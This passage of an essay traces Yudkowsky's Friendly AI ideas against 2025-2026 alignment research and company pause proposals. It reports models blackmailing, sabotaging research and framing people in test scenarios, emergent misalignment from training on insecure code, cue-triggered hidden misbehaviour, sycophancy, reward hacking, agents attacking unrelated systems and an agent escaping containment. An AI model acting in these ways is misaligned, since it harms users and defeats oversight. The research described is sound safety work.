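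The researchers think the models had probably learned from science fiction how an AI in such a plot is supposed to act, and two results support this explanation. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". Training a model on invented stories about AIs that behave well also reduced misbehaviour significantly, even though the stories were not written about blackmail in particular. In a larger experiment, training on stories together with documents about how Claude should behave cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

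A different name does not change the model's goal or the threat to it, so the name's effect is hard to explain if the model was only calculating how to reach its goal. Imitation is therefore probably at least part of the cause. The stories are weaker evidence of imitation, because they might have made the model more ethical in general without changing how it expected fictional AIs to behave.

The high rates also come from a scenario designed to elicit the behaviour. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point of the exercise was to have "something to describe to policymakers". The figures show that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

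An AI's motives have to come from somewhere, as Yudkowsky said, but he was wrong to expect that only evolution or a programmer's decision could supply them. An AI can also pick them up from human writing, which is full of characters who want to live and will threaten people to survive.

Builders can also pass on traits they cannot see in the training data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, April 2026), researchers made a "teacher" model misaligned and had it write sequences of numbers. They deleted every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 187, the section of California's penal code that covers murder. A second model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned, even though the numbers looked harmless.

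### Teaching the reasons

Yudkowsky wanted builders to give an AI both their moral judgements and the thinking behind them, so that it could work out new cases and correct the builders' mistakes. An experiment by Kutasov and colleagues bears on whether learning the thinking helps an AI with new cases. They trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples, then measured how often each version blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The sizes below are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

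| Training examples | Size | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| An AI declines to misbehave in a similar dilemma | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with replies that discuss the AI's ethics and values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with such replies | 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

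In the second row, every example showed the correct action in a situation very like the test, yet the rate fell by only about a third. To get the better replies in the third row, the researchers told the model that wrote them to think carefully about its role and to value honesty and openness. They removed this instruction before training the new model, leaving only the replies. The results were similar when they cut all the sets to the same number of examples, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

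The advice examples are the most interesting because the person has the dilemma and the AI only helps them think about it. The researchers divided Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why, into sections. For each section, they had Claude write a difficult question, draft an answer, and rewrite the answer to fit the section more closely. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent.

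That result also makes the experiment harder to interpret. Rewriting may have given the answers better reasons, but it may also have made them clearer, more cautious or more consistent. The researchers believe the reasons matter most, and the comparison between refusals with and without explanations supports this view, but no version of the experiment changed only the reasons.

Training on advice also helped in situations unlike the tests. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests lowered the test score without reducing misbehaviour in separate automated audits, whereas the model trained on advice did best in those audits overall. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this evaluation. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on similar dilemmas, so their scores are weak evidence of how they behave generally. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar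 situations far more often than Opus 4.5, a later model without that training.

Kutasov and colleagues also taught models the constitution through documents resembling ordinary web pages. The models that remembered it best tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had not merely memorised the text. But the models answered differently when asked about Claude's beliefs than when asked about their own, and even Opus 4.5 did this.

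The work by Kutasov and colleagues only partly resembles Yudkowsky's proposal. They measured how closely models followed the constitution, but they did not insert a mistake into it to test whether a model that had learned the reasons behind it would correct the mistake.

### Small faults that spread

A well-designed Friendly AI was supposed to apply its values in new situations and repair its own faults. Yudkowsky called an innocent mistake "anti-catastrophic", because the AI would trace the cause and change itself to avoid similar mistakes. He also expected mistakes to become rarer as an AI became more intelligent.

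Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found something close to the opposite. They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming tasks. In each example, the AI answered a request for help with code that contained a security flaw, without warning the user. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, writing it more than 80 per cent of the time on new tasks.

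They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers recommended enslaving humans, praised Nazi ideas or gave dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The team had first reported this effect, which it calls emergent misalignment, in February 2025.

Control experiments helped to narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect. In the original tests, neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Because the code was identical, the researchers suggested that the model was learning from the apparent intention behind it. This fits Yudkowsky's view that the reasons behind an action matter, although here the model inferred a bad reason that nobody had stated.

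Betley and colleagues also produced the effect by training on sequences of numbers, and other teams produced it with bad medical advice and risky financial advice. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment scores fell after training on insecure code in all four model families tested, two from OpenAI and two from the Chinese Qwen series. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that some questions drew much worse answers than others. They could partly predict which ones from the model's internal activity before the harmful training, so the model's earlier learning helps determine how the effect spreads.

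Weaker recent models hardly showed the effect, while the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time, so greater capability did not protect against it. A stronger model may be better at finding what its examples have in common, which in this case was a willingness to harm the user.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether developers could prevent or repair the damage with good examples. In some experiments they mixed harmful and harmless examples together. In another they trained a model on insecure code first, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation. They asked the same kinds of questions in two ways, once normally and once with a cue that resembled the harmful examples. These are some of the results for GPT-4o:

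| Training | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% recipes for poisonous fish dishes, the rest safe recipes | A fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, the rest good conversation | A request to answer in a code format | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, the rest good conversation | The same | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | The same | Near 0% | 0.41% |

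The fish recipes are the clearest example of the problem. The model gave no misaligned answers to "I feel bored on a road trip", but nearly one answer in eleven was misaligned when "road trip" was changed to "fishing trip". The model had learned to behave well on subjects other than the sea, without learning that poisoning people is wrong.

Repair worked much better than dilution. After 10,000 good conversations, only about four answers in a thousand were misaligned, even with the cue. But a developer who relied on the usual questions would have concluded that the fault was gone. At that rate, if a widely used model answered a million requests in a code format, about 4,000 of the answers would be misaligned.

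None of these models had the structure Yudkowsky thought necessary. They had no record of why their builders had trained them as they did, so they could not recognise the insecure code as a mistake and discard what they had learned from it. The experiments do not refute his claim about a machine that could do this, but they show that the ability to repair itself does not come automatically with intelligence or with training on a great deal of writing about ethics.

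Good training can also generalize. The advice examples changed how Claude acted in situations they did not mention, just as training on insecure code changed how GPT-4o talked about Nazis. But developers cannot yet reliably predict which lessons will generalize. Kutasov and colleagues write that they do not fully understand why several of their methods work, which limits their ability to predict how the methods will behave in new settings.

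### Rewarding the signs of approval

In 2001 some of Yudkowsky's critics argued that any mind would come to care more about its indicator of success than about success itself. He called this a fallacy and asked why a mind that confused its goal with a counter would not go on to confuse the counter with its belief about the counter. Two years later he made an argument about Hibbard's machine that was similar to his critics' argument.

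Developers who train AI on human feedback are in Hibbard's position, since they reward what people approve of and hope that it is what people need. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and chose the clips in which it seemed to be grasping an object. The system learned to place the hand between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping. Training had strengthened whatever behavior won approval, and the system had no concept of deceiving anyone.

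The most common form of the problem in language models is sycophancy, which Betley and colleagues define as affirming a user's mistaken beliefs instead of giving accurate information. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. In their experiments, people who received flattering answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to make up after a quarrel, yet rated those answers as better. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to give flattery higher scores.

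That April, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that went wrong in this way. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* describes how the chatbot began flattering people extravagantly, encouraging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. OpenAI had tested the update but recognised the problem only when users complained, and it withdrew the update within days. It later explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened another reward that limited flattery.

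Reward hacking is the broader term for exploiting a loophole in how training measures success. A programming model might make a test pass without solving the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that a model that learned to cheat like this could also become misaligned in unrelated situations. Training GPT-4o on insecure code had a similar effect, but in the 2025 study the bad examples came from the model's own successful cheating.

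They greatly reduced the wider harm by telling the model during training that cheating was allowed, so that cheating no longer implied bad intentions. Dubiński and colleagues tested this remedy, called inoculation prompting, in a simpler setting. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction saying it was supposed to. When GPT-4.1 had written the false answers itself, it later behaved well under instructions that differed from the original. But the remedy had again tied much of the bad behaviour to a cue. When the researchers repeated the original instruction, 11.6 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6 per cent when another model had written the false answers.

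This evidence partly supports Yudkowsky's criticism of Hibbard. Systems trained on signs of approval learn to produce those signs, sometimes at the expense of what the signs were supposed to measure. But the machine that fills the galaxy with tiny smiles also plans to take control of whatever produces its reward. Burden et al. expect that a sufficiently advanced system trained on approval would do this, first by fooling people and finally by making sure nobody could interfere. A chatbot's flattery is not evidence of such a plan, because training can produce flattery even in a model that has no goal of scoring highly and no information that a score exists.

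Hibbard's answer, that people should keep correcting the machine, also has some support. OpenAI's users noticed the flattery and got it withdrawn, which they could do because the fault was obvious and the chatbot could not stop them. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods for teaching a model good reasons would not stop it from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

### AI researchers working on alignment

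Yudkowsky expected the AI to help make itself Friendly. He imagined a later researcher writing a book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, which would propose a better design and an entirely different philosophy. He wrote that a perfect Friendly AI would be clever enough to redesign itself along the lines of the new book.

AI systems can now do part of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten faults in other models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to users who try to talk a model out of its rules. The agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve several safety scores at once without making the model much less capable. Their best methods significantly reduced all ten faults. The improvements also appeared on a test the agents had not been trying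 to improve, in longer conversations and in models up to 4.7 times as large.

The researchers also asked 28 experienced people to devise methods for the same tests. Each had up to eight hours and one attempt, and their methods did worse than the agents' best methods. This does not show that the agents are better researchers in general, because people who could see their results and try again might have done much better. A result that is harder to discount is that giving the agents the human ideas as a starting point did not improve their work.

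The agents had an advantage that Yudkowsky's AI would not have had, because other people had already decided what counted as a fault and how to measure it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) deals with work where nobody has done this. Much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check, such as judging whether a body of evidence shows that a new model is safe. The paper argues that AI agents could make systematic mistakes in this work that neither people nor other agents would notice, even if the agents were honestly trying to help. People would then trust a model that was not safe.

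Yudkowsky's plan was open to the same objection. He wanted the AI and its programmers to check each other's reasoning, but if both made the same mistake, neither would correct it. Chen and colleagues guarded against one version of this problem by testing the repaired models in ways the agents had not practised for. These tests protect against an agent that improves a score without fixing the fault, as Anthropic's first attempt to train away blackmail had done, but they cannot reveal a fault that nobody has thought to test for.

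## 2015 to 2026: the case for building first reaches companies and governments

In 2001 Yudkowsky thought that nobody could stop the development of AI, and that careful people should therefore build it before careless ones did. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic later gave similar reasons for starting their companies. Yudkowsky has since changed his mind and wants governments to forbid what those companies are trying to do.

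### From the Singularity Summit to OpenAI

DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, had direct ties to the movement. Shane Legg, a co-founder, had worked for Goertzel at Webmind. Legg and another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, spoke at the Institute's Singularity Summit in 2010, where they got to know Peter Thiel, an investor who supported the Institute. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first backers, and Google bought the company in 2014.

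OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google. In a May 2015 e-mail to Elon Musk, later made public in a lawsuit, Sam Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

In their December 2015 announcement, OpenAI's founders described it as a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and said they wanted to spread AI as widely and evenly as was safe (reprinted in Conn, 2015, *OpenAI Announced*). Fortune (2015) reported their concern that commercial interests guided most AI research. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015), Thiel was again among the funders.

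In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky, who by then expected advanced AI to kill everyone, had done more than anyone else to speed up its development. Altman said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two other founders explained why they were still building superintelligence. They expected it to make the world much better, and they thought stopping it would be risky and difficult. The cost of building it was falling every year and the number of builders was rising, so stopping it would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail.

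Yudkowsky had used almost the same argument against regulation. But the three founders also wanted an international agency to inspect every project above some level of ability or computing power, and suggested a limit on how much AI could improve each year. An agency that could enforce those rules could probably also enforce a temporary halt. Their objection to stopping is therefore strongest against a permanent ban, which would have to hold even after building a superintelligence had become much cheaper.

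### Anthropic's "Race to the Top"

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with five others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster from AI depends on how people build it and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He also argues that one careful company can reduce the risk from all AI companies.

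Other companies can copy the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and may have to match its practices to attract good staff. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

In 2001 Yudkowsky wanted a careful team to finish first so that its AI could protect everyone from later AIs. Amodei denies that his plan means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". But he concedes that a company has the most influence when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

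A new company could also cause a disaster itself, so its good influence has to outweigh the risk it adds. Suppose four companies each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that all four avoid it is 81.5 per cent. Adding a fifth company with a 2 per cent risk lowers that to 79.8 per cent. If its example persuades the others to cut their own risks to 4 per cent, the chance rises to 83.2 per cent. Cutting them to about 4.5 per cent would keep the chance at 81.5 per cent, but the fifth company's example would need a stronger effect to achieve this if competition also made the others hurry.

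Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei's stories about recruits are evidence that companies copy one another, but not that the copying makes up for a faster race.

### Money and gradual release

Yudkowsky had imagined a small team working with donated money. The companies that now lead the field compete for customers and investors. In 2011, Carl Shulman, then at the Institute, and Stuart Armstrong described how the winner of a race to build AI gets most of the benefits, while everyone shares the risk of an accident. They expected those with the most optimistic or "cavalier" attitudes to risk to take the lead. They were writing about states, and a reader asked whether a race between companies deserved attention too.

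OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in November 2026 by selling shares to the public, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. That money can pay for safety research that the Institute could never have afforded. The sale also gives the company shareholders who lose money when it waits.

Yudkowsky had also planned for a single jump to superintelligence, in which it might be impossible to recover from the first serious mistake. OpenAI instead releases a series of increasingly strong models, which it calls iterative deployment. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) traces the idea to GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI was nervous about releasing. He now considers that worry misplaced, and thinks society needs time to understand each level of ability before the next one arrives.

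This method has worked for obvious faults, such as the chatbot that flattered its users. It would not catch an AI that behaved well until it was powerful, and it would help little in a hard takeoff. Altman himself expects periods when companies will have to solve serious safety problems before going further.

### Yudkowsky's reversal

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky did not sign it because he thought it asked for too little. A week later, in *Time* magazine, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike.

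Yudkowsky gave his reasons at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. They argue that developers can't read an AI's goals or choose them precisely, because they now grow an AI instead of designing it. They compare training to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. People came to like sweet food because it helped their ancestors survive, and then invented sweeteners with no calories. They expect a trained AI to similarly want strange things that only resemble what its makers rewarded.

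They also think people would get only one chance to build a superintelligence safely. In 2001 Yudkowsky took this as a reason for the most careful team to go first. He now thinks no team is nearly careful enough, so it makes no difference who goes first.

His new estimate of the danger changes the result of his old calculation about bans. If building a superintelligence carries a 95 per cent risk of extinction, and a failed ban would raise that to 99 per cent, then a ban is worth trying when its chance of working is more than about 4 per cent. With his figures from April 2001, the threshold was 67 per cent. He can therefore support a treaty while remaining quite pessimistic about its chances.

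The treaty would rely on controlling hardware, as Leitl and Hibbard had once suggested. Yudkowsky and Soares want inspectors to monitor anyone who owns more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024. They would also ban the publication of research that could eventually let people train AI with fewer chips. This ban would be much harder to enforce, because researchers can share ideas without leaving any trace at a factory or power station.

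In 2000 Yudkowsky objected when Leitl threatened to bomb AI laboratories. He now accepts the same kind of force, but only from governments enforcing a public agreement. This restriction answers his old complaint that anyone could use Leitl's rule to justify a private killing. A government could still misjudge a laboratory or attack a country that has nuclear weapons.

### The Extropians meet again

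On 9 January 2026 Yudkowsky debated More, Natasha Vita-More and Anders Sandberg online. All four were veterans of the Extropians list. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes the debate and openly sides with the transhumanists.

Yudkowsky said he considered Friendly AI a failed project because nobody can inspect the workings of today's models. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. He would count the treaty as a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war.

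Max More stressed the danger of not building AI. He argued that everyone alive is dying of old age and that advanced AI might prevent it. In the 1990s, Brown had made a similar case for building AI quickly.

By a rough calculation, More's argument is weak against a short pause but strong against a long one, unless the risk of extinction is nearly as high as Yudkowsky believes. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7 per cent of humanity. Even if an AI would end all death as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would save lives overall if it reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point. During a 50-year delay, about half the people now alive would die, so judged only by their interests, the delay would have to reduce the risk by about 50 percentage points. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for caution.

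Yudkowsky's opponents also thought he was wrong to demand perfect safety. They preferred several imperfect safeguards, as in aircraft safety, layered like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. If three safeguards each miss one failure in ten, and do so independently, only one failure in a thousand gets past all three. But a superintelligence that understood the safeguards could look for a plan to avoid them all, and the calculation would no longer hold because the misses would not be independent.

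They also suggested defences against people who misuse AI, including vaccines against engineered diseases. Some hoped that people could keep up with the machines by enhancing their own brains, as Leitl had hoped to do by uploading. Yudkowsky remained sceptical. Vita-More said that the four of them were good people who had known one another for decades, but that they were "not aligned".

### Promises to pause

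The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among the complaints of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. The Center also accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety laws, and of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning the public about it.

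On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of racing to be first with the technology it warns about. They include Soares, several founders of groups that campaign for a pause, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Hofstadter also signed. In 2000, Yudkowsky had wanted him to be among the researchers who got the first nanocomputers. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the signers as a rare coalition.

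A company that promises to stop and then withdraws the promise as the danger grows gives the public little protection. The best defence of Anthropic is that if it stopped alone, it would lose its influence over rivals that kept going. The signers acknowledge that those rivals are also racing to build superintelligence. Their criticism shows why people should not rely on Anthropic's good intentions, but it does not settle whether the world would be safer if Anthropic alone stopped.

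In his essay of 30 November, Amodei defended the strategy that the signers attack, though he admitted to "many mistakes". He wants companies to slow down but still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and the world would lose the benefits of AI.

Amodei (2026) had made that case in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

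In November Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait before using a new frontier model to develop later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days, though that could increase, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft.

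In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop the car, not just slow down. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach the dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six under the proposed law would total 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei says would help. Even the longer total is an upper limit on the delay, since researchers could keep using older models during each wait.

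### Agreed limits

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved.

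Altman and Brockman also worry about losing control of a friendly AI. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond our understanding. They would rather never build a superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. Yudkowsky's Sysop, by contrast, would have governed the solar system without anyone controlling it.

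They want the rules to apply to everyone so that cautious companies do not fall behind. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from the closed system meant to contain it. But the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Yudkowsky had challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation, and the proposal does not yet contain one.

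It does suggest a measure, called perplexity. A language model gives each possible next word a probability. If the word that actually comes next typically gets a probability of one in eight, the model's perplexity is 8. Better models have lower perplexity. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's "loss". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's figures the week before. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a comment that perplexity is better than a limit on computing power, because companies keep finding ways to do more with the same computers. Hibbard's limit of 10¹⁵ operations a second had the same weakness.

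Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work with other companies on shared measures. Kaplan thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and points out that it covers only the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning then teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay under the limit while its models became much more capable. The limit might encourage companies to do more of this later training.

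Verification would also be a problem. Officials can count the chips in a data centre, but they would need access to the model to check its perplexity. The outside evaluators Amodei has called for inside every leading company would help, because they could run the test themselves.

### What has changed since the mailing lists

| Proposal | What would stop or slow down | For how long |
|---|---|---|
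| Open letter, 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Work towards superintelligence anywhere | Indefinitely |
| Amodei's proposed law, 2026 | Using a new frontier model to develop later ones | 60 to 90 days per model |
| Anthropic's own rule, 2026 | The same | 14 days per model |
| Altman and Brockman, 2026 | Passing an agreed limit on capability | Until companies show adequate safeguards |

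Nobody has shown that a long halt is possible, but the difficulty has changed somewhat since 2001, when Yudkowsky worried about a lone hacker in a basement. The strongest models now come from a few companies with enormous data centres, which governments can find. OpenAI and Anthropic have also shown that a leading company can delay its work for a short time and stay in business.

A treaty would still be hard to enforce. Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that inspectors would need very intrusive access to computers and researchers. They also warned that punishment might come too late, because a country that secretly built a superintelligence could become strong enough to ignore it.

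A slowdown in only one country gives its rivals a chance to catch up. In 2002 Yudkowsky predicted that a slowdown would stop democracies before it stopped rogue states, and Amodei has a similar fear about authoritarian governments. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, agrees that China could overtake the United States during a long American pause. Lifland still wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

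In 2002, Leitl could not explain what people would do with the time gained by a delay. Researchers now have real models to study, which is the strongest new argument for slowing down. They disagree about how much time they need. Amodei thinks a year or two would help a great deal, and that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks reducing the risks that far would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an agreement between the two countries.

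## Would the Singularity arrive at all? The argument from 1998 to 2026

Most people who argue about pauses and treaties assume that someone could build a superintelligence fairly soon. Several people around the early movement doubted this. Some expected AI to improve too gradually to count as a Singularity, and others thought it might never reach human level.

### Two outcomes or three

In June 2002, while arguing with Leitl about slowing AI down, Yudkowsky wrote that the only two possibilities were "a successful Singularity or the extinction of humanity". He counted a Friendly AI, or any other way of bringing in "the transhuman cavalry", as success, and a hostile self-improving AI as extinction. He thought only the death of all intelligent life in the Solar System could prevent a Singularity. On this view, catastrophe is the main reason the Singularity might never come, and failed research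 or a ban could only postpone it.

Yudkowsky gave no probabilities, so the figures here are assumed and only illustrate the claim. Suppose that each year brings a 3 per cent chance of extinction and a 1 per cent chance of a Singularity, until one of them happens. The Singularity then comes first with probability 1/(1 + 3), or one quarter. If people double its yearly chance, that probability rises to two fifths, so extinction is still more likely to come first. The chance that neither has happened after 25 years is 36 per cent (0.96²⁵), so 25 years without either would be hardly any evidence against the claim.

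These results depend on the yearly chances staying the same. The table shows what happens if some of them fall by a tenth each year.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Yearly chance of a Singularity | Singularity first | Extinction first | Neither, ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, constant | 1%, constant | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| 3%, constant | 2%, constant | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| 3%, falling | 1%, constant | 76% | 24% | 0% |
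| 3%, falling | 1%, falling | 8% | 25% | 67% |

In the third row, people gradually learn to control the dangers, and catastrophe is no longer the main obstacle. In the fourth, AI research also runs into harder and harder problems, and humanity will probably survive indefinitely without a Singularity. Yudkowsky's claim can therefore be true only if no such stable third state exists.

Leitl objected that nobody knew whether a sudden Singularity would happen naturally. Yudkowsky answered that smart minds build smarter minds, which is a positive feedback loop. That gives reason to expect some acceleration, but it does not show that the loop will be strong enough to run away or that anyone will manage to start it.

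The belief that the Singularity must come could also make people careless about what kind it would be. Clemmensen (1996) argued in *Paths to the Singularity* that because it was inevitable, sooner was better. If the resulting mind was good, people it could have saved would die during any delay. If it was bad, delay was "likely to be futile". He thought it equally futile to try to design a good one, because another group would finish first or the mind would ignore its makers' efforts. His argument about delay fails even if the Singularity was inevitable, since postponing a fatal event by 20 years gives people 20 more years to live.

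### The 1998 discussion

Hanson had already tried to get Vinge's idea examined more carefully. He explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on it, and 13 did. Good was invited but sent no comment. Vinge replied to all 13, and the argument then moved to the Extropians list for two weeks in September 1998.

Hanson's own comment dealt with the intelligence explosion. He described an engineer whose only task is to become 1 per cent smarter, again and again. Believers in an explosion assume that this task stays equally hard while the engineer gets better at it. Suppose the first improvement takes a month. The next takes 1/1.01 months, the one after that 1/1.01² months, and so on, and infinitely many such steps add up to only 101 months. But if the easiest improvements come first, the result is very different:

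| Difficulty of each improvement | Time each one takes | Intelligence after 101 months |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the last | Shorter and shorter | Unlimited |
| 1% harder than the last | Always a month | 2.7 times the original |
| 2% harder than the last | Longer and longer | About twice the original |

A difference of one or two percentage points therefore determines whether there is an explosion. Hanson thought improvements usually get harder. Teachers cover the most valuable ideas first, so each further year of school adds less. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without speeding up. Computers had made engineers far more capable, yet chips kept improving at the same rate because design problems had also become harder.

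Hanson's examples are good evidence about people using better tools, but weaker evidence about a mind that can redesign itself, because an engineer with a faster computer still has the same brain. When another poster argued that an AI could directly pass on everything it learned, Hanson accepted that this would speed up progress, all else being equal, but asked by how much.

Hanson put the same question to Vinge in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998). He wrote that most people would accept such changes over a billion years, whereas Vinge expected them within a few years. Hanson wanted an analysis that supported the shorter time, but Vinge had offered only an analogy with how evolution and human thought had sped things up in the past.

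Max More doubted that speed of thought would be enough to bring about a Singularity. He argued that a human-level mind running very fast would still have to do experiments and wait for the results, and that to change the world it would need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned whether a superintelligence would want to run everything, and pointed out that Richard Feynman never ran for president. Vinge agreed that such minds might prefer to live elsewhere, perhaps on a neutron star, but feared that "second and third rate superhumans" would remain on Earth.

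Vinge also imagined how the Singularity might never happen. Under what he jokingly called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the best possible software would improve only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so a computer a million times faster would bring only twice the gain of one a thousand times faster. Large systems would keep collapsing under their own complexity, and by 2050 analysts would say it had been obvious all along that human-level AI was impossible.

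Unlike most of the participants, Vinge named signs that would help people tell whether the Singularity was coming. If programmers kept designing every detail of their systems, he would bet that it would not arrive. If they began to use unpredictable, "biological" methods to get good performance out of powerful hardware, the Singularity was probably on its way, and he thought the most powerful systems might be best described in biological terms within ten or fifteen years.

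### Failed dreams and long slogs

Vinge (2007) returned to the possibility of failure in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. He still considered the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, but he also described an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which nobody ever works out how to write the software. In this scenario, elderly nerds in retirement homes are still asking in 2040 where the Singularity is. Big projects have failed so badly that customers no longer want faster computers, and manufacturers have stopped making them.

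Vinge then sketched three ways history might continue. In one, the great powers return to threatening each other with thousands of nuclear weapons, and a war ends civilisation in an afternoon. In another, a "Golden Age", the population falls peacefully, everyone becomes well off, and people have thousands of years to organise what they already know. In the third, which he thought much more plausible than the Golden Age, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He noted that nobody knows how long such cycles would last, and that the worst of them could kill everyone.

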